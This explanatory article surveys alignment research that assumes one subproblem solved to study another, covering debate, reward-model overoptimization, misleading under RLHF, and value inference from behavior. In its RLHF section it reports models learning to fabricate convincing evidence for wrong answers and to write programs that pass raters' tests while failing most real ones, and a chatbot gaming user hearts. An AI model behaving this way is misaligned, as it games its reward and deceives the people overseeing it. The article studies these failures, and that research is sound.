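# The Track Record of Assuming One Alignment Subproblem Away to Study Another

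## What it means to assume part of the alignment problem away

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what people want, including systems too capable for people to check closely. Researchers have to work out what people want, put it in a form that a machine can learn from, make sure the machine learned that and not something similar, and keep the ability to correct the machine when it goes wrong. Hardly anyone can work on all of these problems at once, so researchers often assume one is solved and study another. For example, they might assume that the training signal is perfectly correct and ask whether a system that learns from it ends up with the right goal.

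A study that assumes away part of the alignment problem yields a conditional result, of the form "given a solution to part X, Y holds". Its value depends largely on what happens when researchers relax the assumption, which means repeating the analysis or experiment with the assumption weakened or dropped. Alignment researchers have made such assumptions in work on reward modeling, value inference, goal learning, knowledge extraction, shutdown and debate.

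### "Solved" can mean too little or too much

The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong illustrated the basic trap with a story about physics in *Assuming we've solved X, could we do Y* (2018). In 1933, Leó Szilárd has just thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and worried researchers ask whether they could build a bomb, assuming they have solved chain reactions. The answer is trivially yes if "solved" means that they have detailed plans for a working bomb, with all the calculations done and every step feasible for a rich industrial state. But if it means only that some collection of matter supports a chain reaction, the assumption barely helps, because they still need all the details of chain reactions to find out whether a bomb is possible.

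The story came from a real conversation at an informal AI safety conference. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, wanted to find experiments that would test whether debate, a method in which AI systems argue a question in front of a human judge, could produce aligned systems. Partway through, he proposed assuming that the question of defining human values was solved. The group's working definition was roughly what people would answer if they could ponder specific questions for thousands of years.

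Armstrong objected that the definition depends on the circumstances in which people ponder, since somebody could trick or coerce them. Trickery and coercion are also concerns in a debate. If the assumed definition leaves open what counts as trickery, whoever studies debate still has to settle that, and the assumption has saved no work. If the definition does settle it, the assumption also solves much of the implementation problem. In the extreme case, the definition might be computer code that already resolves the contradictions within each person, changes in the population and the question of what an agent is. Asking whether an AI could safely implement human values would then amount to asking whether it can run the code.

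Krueger answered in the comments that the question had been narrower. Debate and related schemes use AI helpers to inform a human's judgment. They aim to reach in seconds the decisions that some trusted process, such as one person thinking for as long as they like, would reach much more slowly, perhaps after billions of years. Researchers can train and test the system on questions that the trusted process answers quickly, but nobody can check the helpers' work on the slow ones, so researchers have to hope that the system generalizes to them. Krueger's worry applies whatever the right definition of values is, which is a fair reason for wanting to set the definition aside. Krueger also proposed separating the process that defines what people want from the means of approximating it. Armstrong agreed that the separation was useful but thought that nobody could yet do it completely.

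An exchange further down the page gives Armstrong some support. A commenter imagined that the human brain contains a hidden state and a cryptographic hash function (a function that scrambles its input beyond recovery), neither of them open to introspection. In each round of thought, the function takes the state and an input and returns a new state and an output. A person with unlimited time can find the output after many rounds by running them all, but developers cannot train a helper to imitate the function. Krueger was not persuaded, since the human in these schemes can always ignore the helpers and decide alone, but did allow that a scheme with limited time must split a problem into pieces and that some problems may split badly. The example is contrived, but it shows that "whatever long deliberation would yield" is not a neutral placeholder, because how the deliberation works may determine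 whether a debate can approximate it.

Armstrong's remedy is to make the assumption precise, in one of two ways. The first is to assume a definite object, such as an algorithm that needs ten years of running time to work out the conclusions people would reach if they debated for a thousand years. Researchers can then ask whether anybody can approximate the algorithm's output in a reasonable time, and whether the outcome of a thousand-year debate is a good definition of human values. The second, for when no full definition exists, is to assume a few properties that any acceptable definition would almost certainly have. For example, under most human values, the extinction of all intelligent life is undesirable, so researchers can ask whether debate would lead to it. A smaller assumption is that telling people informative truths is compatible with their values, and researchers can check whether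 a debating AI does this.

One reader of the post thought this advice was good for communication but less useful for private thinking, since a person who makes a loose assumption usually knows what they mean by it and would waste effort making it rigorous too early. Armstrong replied that the phrase had misled him in his private thinking. In practice, loose assumptions matter most once other people start to build on a result.

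### The parts that researchers assume away

A policy is the rule an AI system uses to choose its outputs, and in current systems it is usually a trained network. During training, a reward function scores the system's behavior, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to raise the score. A programmer can write the reward function for a game by hand, but nobody knows how to write down what makes a chatbot's answer good, so developers train chatbots from human preferences. People compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one, and a separate network called a reward model learns to predict their choices. The developers then train the policy to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

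Training a system on human ratings can go wrong in two places. The first is outer alignment, the problem of finding a training objective that expresses what people want. Raters may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, for example, in which case the reward model learns to favor confidence and so does the policy. The second is inner alignment, the problem of getting the trained system to pursue that objective. Even if the objective is right, the policy may learn a different goal that happened to earn the same reward on the training examples. People who study inner alignment commonly assume that the reward is correct, and people who study outer alignment commonly assume that the system will pursue whatever reward they choose.

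Oversight means checking on a system during and after training by rating its outputs, looking for deception, and correcting it or shutting it down. Many conditional results depend on an assumption about the overseer, for instance that the overseer judges correctly or sees everything relevant. Other assumptions are about the environment, such as how much damage a single mistake can do. Researchers disagree about whether these are safer to make than assumptions about the AI.

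### Why failures carry over better than successes

A conditional result can be positive ("given X, the method works") or negative ("even given X, the method fails"). Relaxing the assumption affects the two very differently.

Write *q*(*M*) for how well a method *M* performs in the real problem, and *q*(*M* | X) for how well it performs when the researcher gets a solution to part X for free. If the free solution can only help, then

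*q*(*M*) ≤ *q*(*M* | X).

An experiment run under the assumption therefore gives an upper bound on how well a method would do without it. Suppose a method has to score 90 before anyone should rely on it. If it scores 60 with the assumed solution, it scores at most 60 without it, so it fails either way. If it scores 95 with the assumed solution, its real score could be 95 or 20, because the positive result rules out only one reason for failure.

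The inequality holds only if the assumption does nothing but remove difficulty, and that is easy to get wrong. Theorists like to assume that an AI maximizes its reward perfectly, because perfect maximizers are simple to reason about. But perfect maximization also makes every flaw in the reward as harmful as it can be. A safety method that fails against such an AI might work well enough with a weaker one, so a negative result of this kind needs the same checks as a positive one.

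Positive results are still useful because if a method works given X, then X is worth working on. But a researcher who isolates one part of a problem may remove what made it hard. *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, lists six assumptions that ordinary science relies on and that may fail in alignment. One is "closedness", the assumption that one can study a phenomenon by itself or in a simplified environment. The essay compares alignment to computer security, where side-channel attacks exploit details that formal models usually leave out, such as a processor's power consumption. A system that optimizes strongly would likewise exploit whatever the researcher's model omits, so the omission could hide the problem the researcher meant to study.

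Conjecture's essay allows simplification. It accepts an assumed limit on an AI's capabilities as a step toward a solution that needs no limit, toward evidence that a real limit exists, or toward a way of enforcing one. Without such a plan, it calls confidence that the limit will hold "just a wish". Conjecture also expects all six assumptions to fail by default, a much stronger claim that the essay makes with little argument. The advice to have a plan is sound even without that claim.

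### When fixing one part makes things worse

Economists ran into a version of this problem in the 1950s. Their standard theory listed conditions that together make an economy efficient. In their 1956 theory of the second best, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if something blocks one of these conditions, the best outcome still available may require departing from the others too. Meeting more of the conditions therefore isn't necessarily better than meeting fewer, though it had been natural to think so.

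For example, a factory makes a product at a cost of $2 per unit, and each unit also causes $6 of smoke damage to the neighbors. Buyers will pay 12 − *q* dollars for an additional unit when the factory already makes *q* of them. The net benefit to everybody, counting the smoke, is 4*q* − *q*²/2, which reaches its maximum of $8 at 4 units. A monopolist ignores the smoke but restricts output to 5 units to keep the price up, for a net benefit of $7.50. Competing firms also ignore the smoke, and they produce until the price falls to $2, which happens at 10 units, for a net benefit of −$10.

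An economist who assumes the smoke away would recommend breaking up the monopoly, because without smoke, moving from monopoly to competition raises the net benefit from $37.50 to $50. The reasoning is correct under that assumption, but in the town with the smoke, following the advice lowers the net benefit by $17.50.

Alignment has a counterpart. If the reward function is correct, a policy should pursue it as faithfully and capably as possible. But if it is flawed, a policy that pursues it less hard may serve people better, and perfecting inner alignment alone could do harm. This is an interaction, because the part that the researcher assumed away changes the answer to the question under study. The inequality above also no longer holds, because being given a solution to one part is no longer guaranteed to help.

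There is some question about how far the theory of second best applies outside economics. David Wiens's *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (2020) separates the mathematical model from its economic interpretation and extends it to many other domains, including the choice of abstract moral and political principles. The mathematics does not require the conditions to be about prices. A more awkward criticism is that the theory tells us little. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, restates the core claim, that with two or more violations there is no assurance that removing one helps and that adding another might, and then dismisses the theory as an exercise in "filling imaginary economic boxes". This complaint has some force for alignment. Second-best reasoning establishes that fixing one part can backfire, but finding out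 whether a particular fix does backfire requires looking at how the parts interact.

### How conditional theorems work in mathematics

Mathematicians have long been comfortable with conditional results. The best-known assumption is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about where a certain function equals zero, which controls how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London told Al Jazeera that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results by assuming it is true. *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, a fact-checking page by plusbeauxjours, reproduces his remark.

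On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Every theorem whose only unproved assumption was the Riemann hypothesis became unconditional, and nobody had to redo any of their proofs.

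That worked because everybody had assumed exactly the same thing. To check this during certification, volunteers isolated the statement of the hypothesis in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which experts had already vetted. No such file exists for "human values are defined" or "the overseer is reliable". Two alignment papers that both assume a reliable overseer may be assuming different things, so an overseer built in the future could satisfy one paper's assumption but not the other's.

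Even in mathematics, the exact wording of an assumption matters. Gary Miller showed in 1976 that a certain test for prime numbers always runs fast if a broader statement, the generalized Riemann hypothesis, is true. Alpöge's method proves that statement as well, so Miller's result is now unconditional. Christopher Hooley's 1967 result on a conjecture of Emil Artin depends on a version that covers a still wider family of functions. Alpöge expected to prove such an extension with more time but had not done so at the release, so Hooley's result remained conditional.

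An assumption can also turn out to be false. Mathematicians knew that the Mertens conjecture, a claim about the size of a particular sum, would imply the Riemann hypothesis. In 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the conjecture. The implication remained valid but could no longer be used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is still unproven. Alignment researchers are usually in a similar position from the start, because they know their assumption is not exactly true. Real raters, for example, make mistakes. A theorem about a judge who never errs gives no guarantee for one who errs 5% of the time, unless somebody also shows that small errors in judging lead only to small errors in the outcome.

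### Four verdicts

When researchers relax an assumption in alignment, then, they mostly have to find out what happens by trying it. The attempt, or the lack of one, can leave a conditional result in any of four states:

- *Transferred*: the result still holds under the weaker assumption, at about its original strength.
- *Transferred with changed numbers*: the result holds in direction, but the size of the effect, or the point at which it sets in, moves enough to matter to someone relying on it.
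- *Reversed*: the method that worked now fails, the method that failed now works, or the action that the result recommended becomes the wrong one.
- *Never tested*: nobody has repeated the work with the assumption weakened, or people have done so only in settings too unlike the original to count.

Each verdict applies to a single finding, because one paper may contain both a theorem that reversed and an observation that transferred. A verdict of "transferred" covers only the relaxations people have tried, so a larger departure from the assumption could still overturn the result.

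An assumption may be "never tested" because it is hard to test, not because researchers were careless. Krueger's question about debate is hard to test because nobody can wait billions of years to see what the trusted process would have decided. Experimenters instead use a stand-in that is easier to obtain or measure, such as a question whose answer they know but the judge does not. This introduces a new assumption to relax, that the stand-in behaves like what it replaces.

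## Letting a model stand in for the human who scores answers

When developers train a chatbot on human preferences, it learns to raise its score on a reward model, which only approximates people's choices. At some point a higher score may stop meaning a better answer. To find that point, researchers would have to collect human judgments on answers from many chatbots at many stages of training, which is expensive. So they often replace the human with a second, larger reward model and treat its scores as the true quality of the answers.

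This effectively assumes that human judgment is fixed, consistent and correct. The larger model always gives the same answer the same score, and its scores count as correct because the experiment has nothing to check them against. Real raters disagree with each other and with themselves, and they sometimes approve answers that only look right.

### The gold-model experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the best-known experiment of this kind at OpenAI and reported it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on human comparisons for an early instruction-following model, as the "gold" reward model, whose scores count as true. A policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model labeled 100,000 pairs, always preferring the answer it scored higher. The researchers set aside 10% of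 the labels for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

They then optimized policies against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the policy generates *n* answers to a prompt, and the one the proxy scores highest is kept. In reinforcement learning, training changes the policy so that its answers score higher. With both methods, the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose for a time and then fell. Pushing a proxy score so far that the true score falls is called overoptimization.

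One question in the paper's appendix was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 answers to choose from, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 100 answers, it picked one about a tornado, which scored −0.34. With 30,000, it picked one about a pothole that damages passing vehicles, which scored 0.55. Scores on a single question are noisier than averages over many, so the rise at 30,000 means little. But because the experiment uses the gold model's score as its measure of quality, the pothole answer counts as an improvement over "A sponge".

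### Where the true score peaks

To compare runs, the researchers measured how far optimization had moved the policy from where it started, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over answers the optimized policy gives, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer is under the new policy than under the old one. It is zero if nothing has changed. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For best-of-*n* sampling, the researchers used the formula log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which gives 1.4 nats for *n* = 10 and 5.9 for *n* = 1,000.

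Write *d* for the square root of the KL divergence and *R* for the average gold score, with the starting policy at zero. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit their curves:

- best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

α determines the early gains, and β determines how quickly they erode. Both depend on the method and the proxy. The second formula fails very close to *d* = 0, where its slope would be infinite.

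*R* peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-*n*, the slope is α − 2β*d*, so the peak is at *d* = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). The gain falls to zero at twice the peak distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log *d*, so the peak is at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and its height is β times that distance. The gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

If α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 for best-of-*n*, values made up for illustration, the score peaks at 0.8 when *d* = 2, or 4 nats, which means choosing among about 147 answers. It falls to 0.76 at *n* = 1,000 and to 0.53 at *n* = 60,000. If α = 0.5 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning, the score peaks at 0.9 when *d* ≈ 4.5, or about 20 nats.

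Small errors in the coefficients can matter a lot to someone using the formulas to decide when to stop optimizing. If β is really 0.18 in both examples, the best-of-*n* peak moves from 4 nats to 4.9, but the reinforcement learning peak moves from 20 to 35.

The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula when they had data only up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted new results well up to *n* = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They did not test the reinforcement learning formula as strictly, though fits to the early part of a run extrapolated reasonably to the later part. The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so the researchers could predict the peak for a proxy of a given size. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence.

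Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mostly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later found evidence for this in a similar setup. It sorted a policy's answers by whether the proxy's training data supported every word choice. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 76% of comparisons when the answers passed this check, but on only 58% when they did not. Answers that failed the check became more common as training went on.

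### What the experiment left out

The difference between what a proxy predicts and what people actually want has two parts:

proxy score − real value = (proxy score − gold score) + (gold score − real value).

The experiment measures the first part and sets the second to zero, which Gao and colleagues called their main limitation. Their example was a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. They also cited deeper problems, including a proof that one cannot infer an irrational person's values from behavior alone.

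They also left out adversarial policies. Their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warned that the laws might break down once models could. A policy that plans ahead could search for outputs that the proxy overrates instead of finding them by trial and error. The usual remedy, collecting new human labels on the policy's new behavior, might then come too late.

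Their last worry was that reward models resemble each other. The gold model and the proxies were all built on the same family of language models, so they probably share some errors. When the gold model and a proxy both overrate an answer, the gold score doesn't fall, so the experiment doesn't detect the error. The pothole answer may be an example, since both models scored it highly. If such errors are common, the experiment understates how much damage optimization does.

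### Putting crowdworkers back in

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested how well prompted language models could simulate people choosing between answers. They ran several training methods twice, once with simulated annotators providing both the training preferences and the evaluation, and once with crowdworkers doing both. Every run started from a 7-billion-parameter model, and the score was how often the annotators preferred the trained model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model.

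Across eleven methods, the simulated and human rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. That figure includes ready-made models such as GPT-4, which are easy to rank. Across the six methods that remain without them, the correlation is 0.94, and the rankings differ only in the order of two adjacent methods. The order was therefore nearly the same with people as in simulation, but the win rates changed. Reinforcement learning won 47% of comparisons in simulation and 55% with people.

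Overoptimization was harder to reproduce. The team first tried a single GPT-4 prompt as the annotator. It agreed with people 65% of the time, while people agreed with each other 66% of the time, so it looked like an excellent stand-in. But when the policy was trained on crowdworkers' preferences, win rates rose and then fell as it scored higher on the reward model, while with GPT-4's preferences they never fell. A developer who relied on this simulation would have kept optimizing for far too long. The simulation also ranked best-of-1,024 sampling well ahead of reinforcement learning, whereas people preferred reinforcement learning.

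Dubois and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was too consistent. They measured how often a single judgment disagreed with the majority of three others, which was 35% of the time for people and only 10% for GPT-4. So they replaced it with a pool of 13 annotators, built from three language models and various prompts, and flipped 25% of the training labels at random. With these changes, the rise and fall appeared. Further tests showed that the random flips were the main cause, since the pool without them showed no decline.

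The team chose the 25% rate because it was the lowest they tried that produced overoptimization. The match with people therefore comes partly from tuning, unlike the best-of-*n* prediction, which was made in advance. Noise also can't be the whole explanation, because Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization without label noise. They probably didn't need noise because most of their proxies were far smaller than the gold model and could not copy it even from clean labels, while a 7-billion-parameter reward model could imitate the labels from one GPT-4 prompt quite easily.

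A stand-in's agreement with people is therefore a poor test of whether it will behave like them once a policy optimizes against it. The noisy simulator was more realistic but worse for training a model to deploy. When people judged the results, the policy trained on it won 43% of comparisons, slightly less than the 44% it had won before this training. The policy trained on GPT-4's preferences won 50%, and the one trained on crowdworkers' preferences won 55%.

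The crowdworkers' preferences were still the final standard, so this study tested whether human judgment is consistent but not whether it is correct. The starting model, when asked who made Berlin, replied that the German people had. The version trained on crowdworkers' preferences gave a paragraph of history that credited the city's growth to "Mayor Otto von Bismarck", but Bismarck was Germany's chancellor, never Berlin's mayor. The crowdworkers preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time. The researchers said it was unclear whether training had made the models more truthful.

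### When the raters are wrong

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the part of the gap that the gold-model experiment sets to zero. The study of RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) used two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. In the other, a model wrote programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to check each one and could write and run their own tests.

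Training raised the raters' approval in every setting, but the share of outputs that were actually correct barely moved. Among questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, raters approved many more of the wrong outputs afterward:

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
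| Questions, reward model trained on public votes between chatbots | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained model fabricated more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests a rater was likely to try. In one case, its program passed all of the rater's tests but only 27% of the benchmark's, while the untrained model's program passed 58% of the benchmark's tests but failed the rater's first one. The raters had not become careless, since those checking programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests for it.

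As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models did become more accurate, and they misled raters far less often when wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, although models can learn to game their training even from correct labels.

In the gold-model experiment, a higher gold score is an improvement by definition. Here human raters took the gold model's place, and the scores they gave rose although the answers were hardly better. A developer who stopped training when human approval peaked could therefore stop much too late. The size of the effect surely depends on the raters and their deadlines, and the study covered only two tasks and fairly small models. The programming reward was also a stand-in for human raters, though it matched their verdicts almost as well as the raters matched one another's.

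Companies with many users can learn from users' reactions instead of paying raters. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this at Meta with the heart emoji that users can attach to a chatbot's message. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. They trained a reward model to predict hearts. Across ten earlier chatbots not trained to earn hearts, its average predictions correlated at 0.95 with the change in the actual rate of hearts.

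They then trained two new versions that gave weight to predicted hearts alongside helpfulness and safety, and tested them on live users. The version with the lower weight earned 9.7% more hearts than the baseline and the other earned 28% more, so the proxy still predicted the direction of the change after optimization. But the safety and helpfulness scores fell, and helpfulness fell further in the version that gave hearts more weight. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and under heavy optimization the model began closing with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" The helpfulness score came from a reward model, so this test doesn't establish how much less useful the model became to people.

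Developers can also retrain the reward model as they go. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if developers split a total distance *d* into *k* equal rounds and train a new reward model for each. Adding up *k* rounds of length *d*/*k* gives

*R* = *d*(α − β log *d* + β log *k*),

a gain of β*d* log *k* over a single round. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and they left both assumptions to future work.

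Meta's social chatbots come closest to a real-world trial of such rounds. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of models, with fresh data and reward models updated along the way. Seven of the eight versions released after launch raised user engagement in week-long controlled tests. This is good evidence that repeated small steps of optimization against a proxy can keep improving a measure taken from real people. Nobody fitted the formula to these releases, so they don't confirm it, and people may engage more with a chatbot that serves them worse. Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up, but the reactions remained noisy even after heavy filtering. They used only two of these models, to help select training examples, and took the main reward from the preferences of trained annotators. They say that how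 to use user reactions effectively in reinforcement learning is an open question.

### The formulas have not had a human test

Studies with human raters have confirmed that overoptimization happens and that a simulator can rank training methods correctly. Whether human scores follow the two formulas, and with what coefficients, is still untested. Dubois and colleagues plotted win rates against proxy scores rather than KL divergence, Wen and colleagues compared models only before and after training, and Han and colleagues tried only two strengths of optimization.

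Later work has mostly kept the gold model and relaxed other parts of the setup. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reproduced the rise and fall with openly available models, then repeated the experiment with 25% of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement among raters. As a remedy, they trained five proxies and gave each answer either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the proxies. This practically eliminated overoptimization in best-of-*n* sampling, with or without the wrong labels. In reinforcement learning, it worked when they added a small penalty for moving away from the original policy.

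But the five proxies used the same data and differed only in their random seeds, so, as Dai and colleagues point out, they may all overrate the same unfamiliar answers. A gold model that made similar errors would not reveal the problem. The remedy has worked in a test with noisy labels, but not in one where people judge the final answers.

The original experiment also left open how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed an answer. In their model, the gold scores of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and developers have *M* comparisons to learn from. Whatever method they use, the average gain is at most

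σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where *K* is the KL divergence they allow and *p* is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. Optimization helps only until *K* reaches roughly the logarithm of the amount of data, and beyond that the data cannot support further gains. More data helps slowly, since 500 times as many comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raise √log *M* by only about 40%.

With a gold model of 70 billion parameters, the measured peaks followed √log *M* closely, although plain log *M* fitted nearly as well. The pattern held when Aouad and colleagues added enough noise to change a third of the labels. They left tests with human preferences, and with policies that are actually trained, to future work.

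The choice of gold model can matter as well. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained one on pairs of Reddit stories, treating the higher-voted story as the better one. It matched 79% of the votes on stories it had not seen. They then used it to train smaller judges, some of which reasoned in writing before giving a verdict and some of which gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories. But the verdict-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons when the judges supplied the reward for training story-writing policies. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, so the written reasoning may not be the cause.

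As with the single GPT-4 prompt, accuracy on a fixed set of answers was a poor guide to what happened under optimization. The gold model's 79% may be a poor guide too, because it was measured on human-written stories, not on the stories the trained policies wrote. Raychev and colleagues say that their ranking depends on this learned reference and is not a general finding about human taste. A smaller follow-up that used a different learned judge as the reference was inconclusive.

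## Inferring human values when human behavior is assumed known

A reward model trained on people's ratings learns their mistakes along with their preferences. Several researchers have examined whether a system could work out what people really want if it watched them for long enough. They assume unlimited evidence of human behavior and ask what would still be missing.

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano assumed that a system has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, including how they would answer any question. The system must then find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". Christiano thought this problem was wide open, even for a person making simple decisions in a toy world.

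Inferring values from behavior is hard because people make mistakes. A system with a perfect model of a beginner at chess can play exactly like the beginner, but to play as well as the beginner wishes they could, it has to know which moves were errors. Christiano therefore called the model of human error "the main affair". Ordinary machine learning can't supply this model because it picks models by how well they predict behavior, and the lookup table of human behavior already predicts perfectly.

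Christiano expected ordinary AI progress to produce good predictors of human behavior anyway, and wanted to know what would be left to solve. If inferring values is hard with a complete table of human behavior, it is at least as hard with only a sample from that table, so this negative result still holds without the assumption of unlimited data.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning finds a policy for a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward function a person is pursuing from their policy, which requires a behavioral model, an assumption about how people turn rewards into actions.

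The simplest behavioral model is that people always act optimally. A more forgiving one, Boltzmann rationality, is that they choose better actions more often:

P(action *a* in situation *s*) ∝ e^(β*Q*(*s*, *a*)),

where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward they can expect if they take action *a* and act optimally afterward. The number β, called the temperature parameter, measures how reliable they are. If one of two actions is better by 1, a person with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time and a person with β = 3 takes it 95% of the time. A third common model, maximal causal entropy, also assumes noisy but roughly optimal behavior.

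Chatbot developers use a model closely related to the Boltzmann model when they train a reward model on comparisons. They assume that the chance that a rater prefers one answer depends only on how much more reward it has than the other.

### Many explanations fit the same behavior

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) does not assume a behavioral model, so the system has to infer one along with the person's values. The paper models a person as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits the observed policy π if *p*(*R*) = π.

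Suppose somebody always eats salad at lunch and cake at parties. At least four pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward at lunch | Reward at parties | What a helpful assistant would serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | salad 1, cake 0 | salad 0, cake 1 | Salad at lunch, cake at parties |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | salad −1, cake 0 | salad 0, cake −1 | Cake at lunch, salad at parties |
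| Ignores rewards and follows a fixed habit | all 0 | all 0 | Anything |
| Takes the highest reward at lunch, gives in to cake at parties | salad 1, cake 0 | salad 1, cake 0 | Salad both times |

Four people behave identically. The first is fully rational, the second is anti-rational with the opposite reward, and the third has no preferences. The fourth has a weakness for cake and is most like the people we know. Watching them for longer doesn't help us tell them apart. Asking them doesn't help either, because answers are also behavior, and an anti-rational person who hates salad would say they love it.

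A planner that ignores the reward function it is given and always returns the person's observed policy π fits the observed behavior for any reward function. In general, therefore, behavior alone rules out no reward function. An AI trying to serve the person can't avoid the problem by hedging across reward functions. Whatever policy it follows, there is some reward function under which it falls short by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

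Scientists face this kind of ambiguity all the time and usually deal with it by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here. Let *K* be the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. The argument has three steps:

1. Anyone with a fitting pair can compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward, which takes one short instruction. So *K*(π) ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *c*₁, where *c*₁ is small.
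2. Anyone with the policy can build the first three rows of the table from it. For example, the rational pair gives a reward of 1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else. So *K*(row) ≤ *K*(π) + *c*₂, where *c*₂ is also small.
3. Together, *K*(row) ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *c*₁ + *c*₂ for every fitting pair, including the true one. No explanation is more than slightly simpler than the three degenerate ones.

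We also can't use simplicity to distinguish the true pair of planner and reward from a pair in which the reward's sign is flipped and the planner flips it back before planning. Both pairs produce the same behavior, and the second needs a barely longer program, but an AI that pursued the flipped reward would do the opposite of what the person wants.

The constants depend on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the true pair is written as the single character "0". In ordinary languages, the constants should be small. Counting running time as well as length doesn't make the approach work.

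Armstrong and Mindermann also argued, but did not prove, that the true pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would favor the degenerate pairs. In an example with two meals, the fourth row is as short as the others, but for a real person it would have to specify every bias and its strength. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as rational, so a program would need extra information to settle whose judgment to follow. The argument is persuasive, but the conclusion that simplicity fails to pick the right answer doesn't depend on it.

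A system needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions: beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. People share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about each other's motives. Examining how a person's brain reaches a decision might also help. If Alice calls with a strong poker hand against a confident opponent, she may want the money and be judging the cards, or she may want the opponent to win and be judging his manner. Her brain would perform different calculations in the two cases, even though she makes the same call. But using that difference would require knowing what different parts of her brain represent.

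### How accurate the model of people has to be

Every system that infers human values makes some assumptions about human behavior, so in practice it matters how wrong those assumptions can be. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors each standard model tolerates, given unlimited data. The optimality model tolerates none. If the inferred reward only has to recommend the right policy, the Boltzmann model works as long as people take the best action more often than any other in every situation. If the reward also has to rank all other policies correctly, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong value of β.

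None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate (how much less people care about a reward for each step they have to wait) or to a wrong account of how actions lead to outcomes. These results apply when the conclusions must be exactly right, and the researchers presumed that a nearly correct discount rate would lead to nearly correct conclusions.

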